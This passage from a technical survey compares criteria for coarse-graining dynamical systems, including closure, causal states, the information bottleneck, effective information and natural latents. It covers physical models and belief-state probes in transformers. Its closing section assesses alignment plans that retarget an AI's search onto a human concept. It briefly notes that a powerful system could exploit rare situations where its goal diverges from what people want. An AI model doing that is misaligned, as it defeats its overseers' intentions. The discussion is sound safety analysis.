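For three partitions of the original hot and cold object, the parts are as follows.

| Blocks | Closure gap (bits) | Second part (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4}, hot and cold | 0 | 0.29 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 0 | 0.48 |

When w is zero, hot-cold ties with the useless coin-toss split. For any w between zero and 0.77, hot-cold has the lowest cost of all seven two-block partitions. Above 0.77, the partition into {1,4} and {2,3}, which has the large closure gap, has the lowest cost.

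### The information bottleneck and the slow modes

The information bottleneck relaxes the requirement that causal states lose no prediction at all. It looks for a summary M of the past that minimises

I(M; past) − β I(M; future).

The first term penalizes memory of the past, and the second rewards prediction of the future. As β grows, predictive accuracy matters more relative to memory, and the solution approaches the causal states. With a smaller β, or a limit on the number of values M can take, the method also merges pasts whose forecasts are similar but not identical. For a Markov chain, the current state X can represent the past, and we take the next state X′ as the future.

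When the bottleneck is limited to two values and judged only on accuracy, it divides the hot and cold object into {1,4} and {2,3}. That label gives 0.25 bits about the next microstate, while the hot-cold label gives 0.19. The object behaves the same way when run backwards, so subtracting the second part in the table from 0.48 gives the same figures. On this small example, the approximate versions of causal states and closure select different partitions.

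Spectral methods help explain why. They find modes, where a mode assigns a number to each state so that the expected number one step later is the current number multiplied by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. In the object, the pattern +1 for hot and −1 for cold has the factor 1/2. The pattern 1, −3, −1, 3 has the factor −1/2, so it shrinks just as quickly and is equally predictable, but it changes sign at every step instead of persisting. Grouping states by the sign of the first pattern gives hot and cold, while using the second gives {1,4} and {2,3}.

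Geiger and colleagues give a three-state chain in which the alternating mode dominates.

| Current state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The chain is strongly lumpable for the partition {1,2}, {3}, but the bottleneck and the method of Deng and colleagues both choose {1}, {2,3}. Geiger and colleagues present this as a failure to find the optimal partition, which is correct for the objective they minimize. But under the lumpable partition, the current coarse value gives only 0.003 bits of information about the next one. Under the partition the two methods choose, it gives 0.64 bits, with a closure gap of 0.001 bits, which makes that partition the better choice for prediction. Requiring a closure gap of exactly zero can therefore mean losing nearly all of a variable's predictive information to remove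 a negligible error.

### Fast mixing and rare jumps

The methods agree much more closely when a system mixes quickly within blocks and seldom jumps between them. Suppose the object changes temperature with probability 1/100 at each step instead of 1/4, and otherwise moves among states of the same temperature in the same proportions as before.

| | Changes temperature 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 100 |
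|---|---|---|
| Bits that hot-cold gives about the next microstate | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Bits that {1,4} and {2,3} gives | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Factor for the hot-cold mode | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Largest other factor, ignoring its sign | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Weights w for which hot-cold is the best two-block partition | above 0, up to 0.77 | all above 0 |

The bottleneck, the spectral method and every weighted cost with w above zero now select hot and cold. The hot/cold label is also a better approximate natural latent between successive states, with its total error falling from 1.11 bits to 0.21. Exact causal states and EI still don't favor this label. Exact causal states merge nothing because the four rows of the matrix differ, and the microstate has a higher EI than the label, 1.12 bits against 0.92, as it must when the blocks are equal in size.

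Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, prove a general result of this kind, that under strong compression the most predictive variable is the slowest one. When β is very small, the best summary does not depend on the system's state at all. Once β passes a threshold, the summary begins to depend on the state, and just above that threshold it does so almost entirely through the slowest mode. The second mode's contribution shrinks exponentially with the product of the prediction interval and the gap between the two modes' decay rates, and it vanishes for systems at equilibrium.

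The theorem assumes Markov dynamics, a system in its long-run distribution and a discrete set of decay rates. It also works in continuous time, where a mode with a real decay rate can't alternate in sign, so the problem with the factor −1/2 doesn't arise. Schmitt and colleagues found numerically that further modes appear in order at further thresholds, but the proof covers only the first. Physicists have used a similar form of the bottleneck for renormalisation, which averages out fine detail and keeps the variables that matter at large scales, whereas the theorem is about slowness in time.

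### When the separation is weak

Without a clear separation of time scales, the result depends on the cost function. Amjad and colleagues tested this on random chains of 100 states, built from three groups of 25, 25 and 50 states and mixed with noise. Their search recovered the groups more easily when the chains tended to stay inside them. When the members of a group had similar transition probabilities but no tendency to stay together, the best weight w was near zero without noise and about 0.4 with heavy noise. They suggest that noise makes more partitions resemble sequences of coin tosses, which the closure gap can't distinguish from good variables. On letter sequences from *The Great Gatsby*, w = 0.8 gave the most meaningful groups of characters, while the closure gap alone gave groups that had little to do with vowels, consonants, digits or punctuation.

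Some disagreements come from the search rather than the criterion. Geiger and colleagues modelled a gene that switches on and off slowly while the cell makes and degrades up to 100 copies of a protein, giving 202 states. Grouping the states by whether the gene is on is lumpable to within numerical precision. Their algorithm, which at each step merges the pair of blocks that loses least, found this grouping only after they fixed one of the two blocks in advance.

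A finer partition can also be further from Markov than a coarser one. Schmitt and colleagues simulated a noisy particle moving in a landscape with two wells. A particle that has just crossed from the left well to the right is probably still near the top of the barrier and likely to cross back, so the previous block helps predict the next. The coarse process had more memory with four blocks than with two, since four blocks have more boundaries where this happens. With many blocks the memory faded again, because each block then corresponded to a precise position.

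### Errors over many steps

A coarse model that is nearly right for one step may be wrong after a thousand. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* studies the error from running the coarse chain and then spreading each block's probability over its microstates in fixed proportions. The total error after k steps is at most the initial error plus k times the largest single-step error. No better bound of this form holds for all chains. Time-scale separation doesn't guarantee a better bound, since *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) proves that chains made of nearly separate parts can reach this one exactly.

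In many chains, the error stays far below the worst-case bound because the effect of earlier errors fades. Suppose an analyst models the altered hot and cold object as if both hot states still turned cold with probability 0.25. Each step can add at most 0.01 to the error in the probability of "hot", so after 100 steps the worst-case bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can be off by more than 1. The actual error settles at about 0.007.

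When a system rarely jumps between blocks, small errors in the jump probabilities can build up into large forecast errors. Suppose a system leaves block A with probability 0.001 from one microstate and 0.003 from another, and leaves block B with probability 0.001. If it is in the first microstate for 90% of its time in A, it spends 45% of its time overall in A. An analyst who averages the two microstates equally, as the EI calculation does, gets an exit probability of 0.002 and predicts 33%. That exit probability is off by only 0.001 for each microstate, but this is as large as the jump rate from B. Weighting the microstates by their long-run frequencies always gives the correct long-run shares, but it doesn't guarantee correct forecasts in the meantime. Time-scale separation makes blocks easy to identify, but it also requires a tighter tolerance on the probabilities of moving between them.

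### Maximising effective information under a constraint

Several recent methods combine criteria by using one to constrain another. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, look for the coarse description with the highest EI among those that still predict the microstate to within a chosen error. They need the constraint because their variables are continuous. They point out that a macrostate that is always the same number would otherwise get a high score, because its dynamics are noiseless, even though it contains no information about the system.

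Their neural network first transforms the microstate into an equally long list of numbers, using a function that it can run in reverse. It keeps the first q numbers as the macrostate and discards the rest. A second network predicts the next macrostate. To recover a microstate, the model replaces the discarded numbers with random noise and runs the function in reverse.

For each q, Zhang and Liu train networks to predict the next microstate as accurately as possible. They then compare the trained models and keep the value of q with the highest EI per dimension. Predictive accuracy therefore determines what the variables are, and EI is used only to choose how many to keep, even though the paper defines the problem as maximising EI. This gives the method more in common with the information bottleneck than its stated objective suggests.

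*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* distinguishes closure, which requires the coarse dynamics to reproduce what happens at the coarse level, from Zhang and Liu's constraint, which requires that a macrostate can stand in for the microstates it replaces. On this account, a usable coarse description needs both errors to be small. A small constraint error is hard to achieve with variables like temperature, which carry very little information about any particular molecule.

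### Dynamical reversibility

A newer family of scores doesn't require choosing a partition first. These scores use the singular values of the transition matrix, which measure how strongly one step preserves the differences between starting distributions. If every state has exactly one successor and no two states have the same successor, all the singular values are 1 and the step can be undone. Noise, or different states leading to the same successor, pushes some of the values towards zero. The method averages the singular values (or a power of them), discards those at or below a threshold ε and averages the rest. The increase in the average is the degree of emergence. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) extends the idea to continuous systems with Gaussian noise. It distinguishes clear emergence, where some singular values are exactly zero, from vague emergence,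 where the analyst has to choose a positive ε.

In Hoel's eight-state chain, two singular values are 1 and six are 0. The average is 0.25 over all eight and 1 over the two nonzero values, so the gain is 0.75 and the emergence is clear, in agreement with EI.

EI and the singular-value score disagree on the two-flip chain. The chain's singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives a gain of 0.5, even though no partition of the chain has higher EI than the microstate. Spectral methods based on eigenvalues find nothing, because the chain has no slow mode and its state after two steps doesn't depend on where it started. The zero singular values come from two pairs of identical rows, and each pair is a causal state. Identical rows always produce a zero singular value, so any fully observed Markov chain with fewer causal states than microstates shows clear emergence by this measure. The converse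 is false, because the original hot and cold object has four distinct rows but one zero singular value. It shows clear emergence with a gain of 0.19, although each of its microstates is its own causal state.

The score can be computed without a partition, but it doesn't produce one. Rebuilding the matrix from the large singular values alone may give negative entries and rows that don't add up to 1, so the result need not describe a random process. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* reports that the method's originators obtain blocks in a further step, by clustering states whose rows look alike along the leading directions. Hoel adapted the singular values as a quick estimate for Causal Emergence 2.0, leaving out the first because it is at least 1 in every Markov chain and so gives no information about a particular system.

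### State space compression and the reply to it

The state space compression framework of Wolpert and colleagues makes the purpose of a coarse description part of the problem. The analyst begins by specifying the detailed process, an observable of interest, a measure of how bad a wrong prediction is, and a weighting of near and distant times. The framework then asks for three things: a map from microstates to macrostates, a rule by which the macrostates evolve, and a rule for reading the observable off the macrostate. The best combination minimises

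prediction error + cost of computing + cost of the initial measurement,

with the first two averaged over future times. For a flock of birds, the observable might be the centre of mass and not the position of each bird. Wolpert and colleagues also mention computer processors, which guess the outcome of an if-then instruction before they have evaluated it. A guess is worthwhile only if the predictor is both accurate and cheap to run.

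The best description of the hot and cold object depends on what the analyst wants to predict. For future temperature, the hot-cold split gives a perfect and very simple model. Predicting whether the object will be in {1,4} at the next step requires more detail, because the current temperature provides only 0.05 bits of information about that, while the microstate provides 0.25.

Crutchfield and colleagues replied to a preliminary version on behalf of computational mechanics, and questioned whether the framework was more than new vocabulary. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory already covers how to compress data while limiting a chosen kind of error. If the observable is the whole future, and accuracy takes priority over minimizing the macrostate's entropy, the solution is the causal states and the minimized entropy is their statistical complexity. They also objected that the framework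 provided no procedure for finding macrostates and that its examples were ad hoc, and said its proponents should show a case where it succeeds and existing methods fail.

The criticism about procedures is fair, since the framework defines an optimum but gives no method for finding it. Their complaint that the framework restricts microstates to Markov processes is weaker, because Wolpert and colleagues say explicitly that they don't require this. The reply also overlooks the difference between the number of bits a predictor must remember, which entropy measures, and the work of updating them, which it doesn't. Two summaries of equal size can differ enormously in how long it takes to compute the next value, which would matter to a scientist with a limited computer.

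### Can the system set the tolerance?

All of these methods require the analyst to choose something, such as ε, β, w, the number of blocks or the observable. Well-separated time scales can make some of these choices clear. Schmitt and colleagues added a small barrier inside each of the two wells, making four, and measured how much information a summary with a given number of values could give about the particle's future. With weak noise, the information rose to about two bits at four values and then levelled off. With strong noise, it levelled off at about one bit with two values, because the particle crossed the small barriers so easily that knowing its exact well no longer helped predict its future. In both cases, the levelling off was clear enough that an analyst with a somewhat different tolerance would have chosen the same number of values.

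The levelling off still depends on the prediction interval. Even with weak noise, the particle eventually crosses the small barriers, long before it is likely to cross the large one. Forecasts over a short interval should therefore use four blocks, and forecasts over a much longer interval should use two. In systems whose time scales overlap, there is no levelling off, so a small change of tolerance can change the partition.

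## Physical models, recorded data and trained networks

Some systems pass an exact test because their parts are interchangeable, which produces the equal probabilities the test requires. Rosas and colleagues derive closed variables for several standard models of this kind. Four of these models show what produces closure and how easily it can fail.

### Counting molecules in the Ehrenfest gas

The Ehrenfest model describes a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays. A microstate records the chamber of every molecule. The coarse variable is z, the number of molecules in the first chamber, which falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are in each chamber, so z is strongly lumpable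 and therefore closed. For 40 molecules, 41 values of z replace about 10¹² microstates.

Placing particular molecules therefore gives no extra control over future counts, and a simulation of the count can leave out individual molecules. Rosas and colleagues also cite a model of refugees moving between locations. Under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is closed, so the computation needed for an exact simulation depends mainly on the number of locations, not the number of people.

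The count is not a natural latent between consecutive states. Suppose a molecule moves at every step, and an observer sees 20 molecules in each chamber. The previous count was either 19 or 21, with equal probability, so the observer has one bit of uncertainty about it. Averaged over the long-run distribution, the uncertainty is 0.98 bits. If the chosen molecule moves only half the time, the uncertainty rises to about 1.5 bits, because the count may also have stayed the same.

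Mediation fails by much more. Consecutive microstates share 34.7 bits of information because only one of the 40 molecules moves at each step. The count captures 2.7 of those bits, and the other 32.0 concern the locations of individual molecules. The table compares the count with two other variables for the same 40 molecules.

| Variable | Closure gap (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) | EI (bits) | Effectiveness |
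|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the first chamber | 0 | 32.0 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.86 |
| Whether that number is odd or even | 0 | 33.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full microstate | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 34.7 | 0.87 |

Every variable in the table is closed, but the other criteria rank them differently, and none ranks the count first. EI is highest for the microstate, which also has the smallest total error as a natural latent. Effectiveness is highest for the odd-even label, which is perfectly predictable because it flips at every step, though it seems useless as a description of a gas. The label is also the only nontrivial variable that the current and next states each determine exactly. It leaves nearly all the information they share unexplained, so no exact natural latent exists. If the chosen molecule moves only half the time, the label is equally likely to flip or stay the same, and its effectiveness is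 zero.

This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's temperature example. The distant chunks of gas in that example share almost nothing except temperature, whereas consecutive states of the Ehrenfest gas share the locations of nearly all the molecules.

### Energy in the Ising model

The Ising model describes n magnetic spins that each point up or down. In the version that Rosas and colleagues use, chance picks one spin at each step, and that spin flips with probability

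(1 + tanh βΔE) / 2,

where ΔE is the energy that the flip would release and β is larger at lower temperatures. They conclude that the total energy is closed, on the assumption that the Hamiltonian, the formula for the energy, gives the same value when any two spins trade places.

This assumption means that the energy depends only on how many spins point up, as it does if every spin interacts equally with every other. The number of up spins is then closed for the same reason as the number of molecules in a chamber. The energy is also closed if each of its values corresponds to a single number of up spins, or if reversing all the spins leaves the energy unchanged and no other different numbers of up spins share the same energy.

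The derivation needs this extra condition because other coincidences can break closure. Suppose three spins have energy (k − 1)², where k is the number pointing up. The energy is 1 when no spins are up and also when two are. With none up, every possible flip lowers the energy to 0. With two up, two of the three possible flips lower it to 0 and the third raises it to 4. An observer who knows only the energy therefore can't give the right probabilities for both cases.

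The usual Ising model does not satisfy the assumption, because its spins sit on a lattice and interact only with their nearest neighbours. In a ring of six spins, for example, the energy depends on how many neighbouring pairs point in opposite directions. There are two such pairs when one spin is down, and also when three adjacent spins are down. Flipping the single down spin aligns all the spins and gives the lowest possible energy, but no single flip can do this when three adjacent spins are down. The two states have the same energy but different probabilities for the next energy, so energy is not strongly lumpable.

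### Random walks on modular networks

A modular network consists of communities of nodes, with strong links inside communities and weak links between them. In the model of Rosas and colleagues, all links inside communities have one weight and all links between communities have another. At each step, a walker moves with probability q. When it moves, its chance of taking each available link is proportional to that link's weight.

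The label of the walker's community is closed because every node in a community has the same total weight of links to each of the other communities. Stronger internal links make the walker stay longer in each community but don't affect closure, which would hold even if all the weights were equal. In a real network with uneven links, nodes in the same community would usually have different chances of leaving, and closure would hold only approximately.

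The size of the current community is also closed. In a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, an observer who knows only whether the walker is in a small or a large community can predict the sizes of the communities it will visit as well as someone who knows the exact node. The network therefore has at least three nested levels that are closed: size, community and node. The size level is closed even though it merges communities that share only their number of nodes.

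Each node is usually its own causal state, because a walker's probability of staying at its current node differs from its probability of moving to any particular other node in the community. The nodes of a community merge into one causal state only if these two probabilities are exactly equal. With stronger internal links, the probability of moving to a particular node falls as the community grows, so in the example the two can be equal for communities of 10 nodes or of 20, but not for both.

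### Recalling patterns in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory with n neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1). It stores patterns of activity in the connections between neurons. The weight of the connection between two neurons is the product of their values in a stored pattern, summed over all the patterns and divided by n. A neuron's input is the sum of all the neurons' states, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to that neuron. The higher the input, the more likely the neuron is to be on next.

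The coarse variable is a list of overlaps, one for each stored pattern. An overlap is 1 if the network's current state matches the pattern, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Substituting the weights into the formula for the input gives

input to a neuron = sum over patterns of (the neuron's value in the pattern × the overlap with that pattern).

The overlaps therefore determine every neuron's input and the probabilities for the next state of the whole network. Closure requires only that they determine the probabilities for the next overlaps. The overlaps lose no predictive information, so the causal states can't be finer than the overlaps. If the neurons are noisy and no stored pattern is a weighted sum of the others, the causal states are exactly the distinct lists of overlaps.

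The overlaps can also be an approximate natural latent if the parts are large groups of neurons at the next step. Given the current overlaps, the neurons' next states are independent, so mediation is exact. With few stored patterns and moderate noise, each group also gives a good estimate of the overlaps, much as each batch of flips gave a good estimate of the bias of Carol's coin. Closure, causal states and natural latents therefore come much closer to agreeing here than on the Ehrenfest gas.

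However, the derivation requires every neuron to connect to itself and all neurons to update at once, and many Hopfield networks have neither feature. Without self-connections, a neuron's input also depends slightly on its own state. If only one neuron updates at a time, the rest keep their states, and with three or more patterns the overlaps generally no longer determine the probabilities of the next overlaps.

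### A score for recorded data

Researchers who record a flock or a brain don't know its transition matrix, so they have to estimate scores from the data. The theory in *Reconciling emergences* provides a relatively simple one, Ψ (psi). Let V be a proposed coarse variable and X₁ to Xₙ the parts of the system. Then

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)].

If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than the separate predictions of its parts added together, and V counts as emergent under the theory. A negative value is inconclusive. Closure instead compares V with all the parts taken together.

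A model of random walkers shows how far Ψ and closure can diverge. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) studies walkers on a line, with springs between neighbours and random noise acting on each walker. The coarse variable is the centre of mass. Each spring pulls its two walkers equally hard in opposite directions, so the springs do not affect the centre of mass, and it is closed at every coupling strength. Even without springs, such a system can have emergent properties by these measures, and Liardi and colleagues suggest that "statistically autonomous" may be a better description.

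Their formulas can be applied to ten walkers with no springs and no force pulling them back to their starting points, using the centre of mass at step 10 to predict it at step 11. The current centre of mass provides 1.73 bits about the next one. Each walker alone provides 0.07 bits, which sums to 0.69 bits for all ten. Ψ is the difference, 1.04 bits, even though the walkers never interact. Adding weak springs lowers Ψ, because each walker then provides more information about the centre of mass, while the centre of mass predicts itself as well as before. Ψ therefore depends on the coupling but doesn't measure how strongly the parts interact, while closure gives the same result in all these cases.

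### Simulated flocks and schools of fish

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out that Ψ counts some information more than once. If ten birds all carry the same information about the flock's next position, the formula subtracts it ten times. Their first correction adds it back nine times. They estimate the shared information as the smallest amount that any one part provides. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups.

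The first test used a simulation of ten birds that steer towards the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions. The strength of avoidance varied, with 20 simulations for each setting. The second test used recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese freshwater fish, with 10,000 time steps from each school at 20 frames per second. The coarse variable in both tests was the centre of mass, and the prediction interval for the birds was one step. Both analyses used changes in each animal's distance from a central point to reduce the information that positions automatically share.

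| System | Ψ without correction | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flock, no avoidance (rigid) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simulated flock, strong avoidance (nearly random) | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Six schools of fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

For the rigid flock and the fish, the correction changes the result from inconclusive to clear emergence. Without it, the flock with moderate avoidance scores highest, but after all the corrections the rigid flock does. The system and the coarse variable stay the same, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the estimator.

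Sas and colleagues expected a positive score for every school, because the fish visibly move as a group. The corrected result matches that expectation, but real fish have no known right answer to check it against. The estimate of shared information is also debatable, because it can be positive even when the parts are independent. For the ten walkers without springs, the first correction would add another 0.62 bits, although the walkers share no information.

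The fish study calculates Ψ and related measures for one variable chosen in advance, the school's centre of mass. It doesn't calculate a closure gap or compare the centre of mass with alternatives such as the school's average direction, so it can't show whether different criteria would select the same variable.

### Estimation error and choices made in advance

Sas and colleagues mention earlier uses of Ψ on gene regulatory networks and human brain dynamics. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes NIS+, a successor to Zhang and Liu's neural network. NIS+ maximises effective information directly and, according to the survey, found coarse variables in both simulated and real brain data. An investigator using Ψ has to propose the coarse variable, while NIS+ learns one. If the two methods favoured different variables, the cause could be the criterion, the range of candidates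 or the estimator. To isolate the effect of the criterion, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same recording, with the same parts, time step and candidate variables.

Estimation error can make criteria appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose we simulate an Ehrenfest gas of ten molecules for 10,000 steps, as many as Sas and colleagues used for each school, and estimate the probabilities by counting. The count of molecules is exactly closed. But the gas has 1,024 microstates, so we would see each one only about ten times. Chance differences between microstates would look like useful information, and the estimated closure gap would be roughly 0.08 bits. This is more than twice the true gap of 0.035 bits in the slow-switching chain, so an exactly closed variable could look worse than a nearly closed one.

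The same upward bias in estimates of mutual information from limited data tends to make uncorrected Ψ too low. If each estimate is 0.02 bits too high, Ψ for ten parts is 0.18 bits too low, because one inflated term raises the score and ten lower it. For 100 parts, the error is almost 2 bits. The first correction removes most of this bias but introduces another, because it adds nine times the smallest of the ten estimates, and the smallest of ten noisy estimates is usually below the true minimum.

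Causal states are even harder to estimate because the ε-machines are so large. An analyst can make the calculation feasible by first reducing a recording to a few variables, but can then apply the criterion only to functions of those variables. If the reduction discards the best variable, no criterion will pick it out, though the criteria may still agree on another.

### Belief states in small transformers

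Neural networks avoid part of this problem because experimenters can generate the training data from a process they know exactly and record everything that happens inside the network. Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols). For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer.

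The training data in these experiments come from hidden Markov models. Such a model is a Markov chain that produces a token at each step while its state stays hidden. The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Pasts that lead to the same belief give the same forecasts, so they belong to the same causal state. If different beliefs always lead to different forecasts, then pasts in the same causal state also lead to the same belief. For example, in the three-state chain that had infinitely many causal states after coarse-graining, each causal state was a different belief about whether the chain was in b or c.

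Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the belief from the residual stream, and its output closely resembled the fractal. The resemblance was closer when the network's predictions were better. The network grouped pasts with equal forecasts, as exact causal states do, and also placed similar beliefs close together.

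Mess3 is a weak test of what the network tracks beyond the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this process the belief is an exact linear function of the next-token probabilities. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next-token prediction.

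### Networks that prefer to split the world into parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five processes running at once, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Each combination of outputs was a single token, and nothing in the tokens showed that there were five processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but because the processes are independent, five separate beliefs with ten dimensions in total carry the same information. Eleven dimensions covered 95% of the variation in the trained network's activity, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135.

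They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each process loses predictive information. At every noise level, the networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. The factored form persisted under light noise, but under heavy noise the representations later expanded, recovering some of the lost information.

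These networks first learned a smaller summary than the causal states, losing some predictive information. That makes them more like the information bottleneck, although their tendency toward a smaller summary came from the network and its training, not from an explicit penalty. Counting dimensions doesn't prove that the lost information is entirely absent, since a network could store it in directions that vary very little. Recurrent networks, an older design, showed a similar tendency, but larger ones matched the predicted dimensions less closely.

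In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended the work to processes that influence each other, which they call agents because each one's outputs are the other's inputs. A transformer trained on two such agents represented a separate belief about each, and linear probes explained at least 99% of the variation in those beliefs. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the corresponding forecast. The network therefore uses these representations, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

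Ehrlich and colleagues also coarse-grained the data by hiding one agent's outputs. The optimal belief for their test process needs 8 dimensions when both agents are visible and about 22 when one is hidden, because the observer must then track correlations between the agents. Transformers trained on the two kinds of data needed an average of 16 and 27 dimensions, respectively, to cover 95% of the variation. In all ten comparisons, the network with less to observe used more dimensions. As in the three-state chain, removing detail from the observations made the best predictor more complicated. Two learners that observe the same world at different resolutions may therefore form internal variables that differ in more than their level of detail.

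The factored description may not be unique either. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two variables can be described as two agents in feedback, but they leave open which description a transformer tends to learn if a process allows several.

### Language models and natural-looking text

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models (about 2 to 9 billion parameters) that had not been trained for the task. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the 40 themselves, so the sequences were unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

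After that point, linear probes recovered the belief states well, with R² (the share of the variation that a probe explains) peaking between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities could provide, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation there, that the networks encoded only those probabilities. When the researchers inserted a different belief over the last ten letters, the predictions moved towards those implied by that belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

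These figures overstate how closely the models follow the optimal predictor. The outputs of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the six, were typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. In all but one family, probes also did surprisingly well when the letters came from a simplified process with no memory. Balcells and colleagues therefore rely on differences between conditions, which matched the theory's predictions fairly well. They acknowledge that their interventions might work by changing only the information about the next letter.

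Ordinary text has no known hidden Markov model, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text with a hidden variable planted in it. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to a neighbour on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

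A probe on this transformer had an R² of 0.49 for the optimal belief about the hidden variable. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. But a control network, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other directions at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's R² therefore requires only recognising the eight directions, and at most the remaining 0.08 reflects the order of the ring.

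The arrangement of the eight directions inside the network is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the network's activity for each direction, using only text before the first switch so that traces of the previous direction could not create a false ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best, whereas in the control network its fit was unremarkable. Neighbouring directions lead to similar futures, so a network that organises its variables by their forecasts should place them close together.

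### What these experiments leave untested

In each of these experiments, the researchers calculated the optimal belief before looking for it in the network. This is a reasonable test of whether networks represent something like causal states, but finding one variable with a probe doesn't show that the network lacks others.

The experiments also mostly avoid cases in which the criteria disagree. A network that predicts the full record of the hot and cold object as well as possible has to distinguish all four microstates, whatever the other criteria select. Training on prediction therefore favours causal states over the alternatives whenever the network has enough capacity to represent the detail. The noisy-token experiment is the most informative exception, because it involves a trade-off between accurate prediction and a simpler representation.

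To test closure, one would choose a function of the network's activity and measure whether the rest of the activity improves forecasts of that function's next value. *Architecture Before the Formula* (Rosario Freytes, 2026) analyses a simplified model of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. In that model, two measurements of what later computations can access are enough to predict how training will change them, but one alone is not. This is closure during training, derived from equations and not measured in a trained model.

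A test of natural latents would need at least two separate parts, such as two passages from the same document. If probes could recover the same variable from the network's activity on either passage alone, that would be evidence of redundancy. Mediation is harder to show, because the variable would have to account for everything the two passages have in common. None of the transformer experiments above measures the error in either condition.

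## What disagreement means for alignment plans built on natural abstractions

If an AI system's model of the world already contains a concept such as "what the user wants", some alignment researchers want to find that concept and make it the system's goal. This works only if the system's concepts are close enough to human ones, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

### Retargeting the search

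Wentworth describes the best-known version of the plan in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that the AI system ends up with an internal concept for some suitable target, and that it contains a search process, a component that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Given both, Wentworth's post proposes three steps:

1. Find the internal concept that matches the chosen target, such as human values, the user's intention or willingness to accept correction.
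2. Find the search process.
3. Write the concept into the search process as its goal.

The system will keep learning, so engineers would probably have to repeat this during training. The target could still "fall apart" if the system changes the basic concepts it uses to describe the world. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) still treats this plan as typical of a family of plans and lists gaps in the theory. Natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but they provide little information about the law itself or how a network represents the variables. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the agenda has one to ten full-time researchers.

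Different parts of the plan need different properties.

| What has to work | Property the concept needs | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| People find the concept in the AI system | Translatability | Natural latent |
| The system pursues it without exploiting errors | Usefulness for control | Strong lumpability under every available action |
| The concept survives further learning | Stability | Informational closure, in part |

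Translation only has to work in one direction, from the AI system's variables to the human concept. If the concept is a function of those variables, it doesn't matter how many other concepts the system has. But *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) points out that researchers need an accurate account of both the human concept and the network to check the match.

Control is more demanding because an optimizer changes which situations occur. According to the 2023 plan, approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere. If the stated goal is always within ε of what people want, the best plan by that goal is within 2ε of the true best. A goal that matches well in ordinary situations but fails in unusual ones is dangerous because a powerful system could deliberately bring about an unusual one. A closure gap can hide this failure because rare situations add almost nothing to the gap. A tolerance on the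 largest difference between microstates would detect it.

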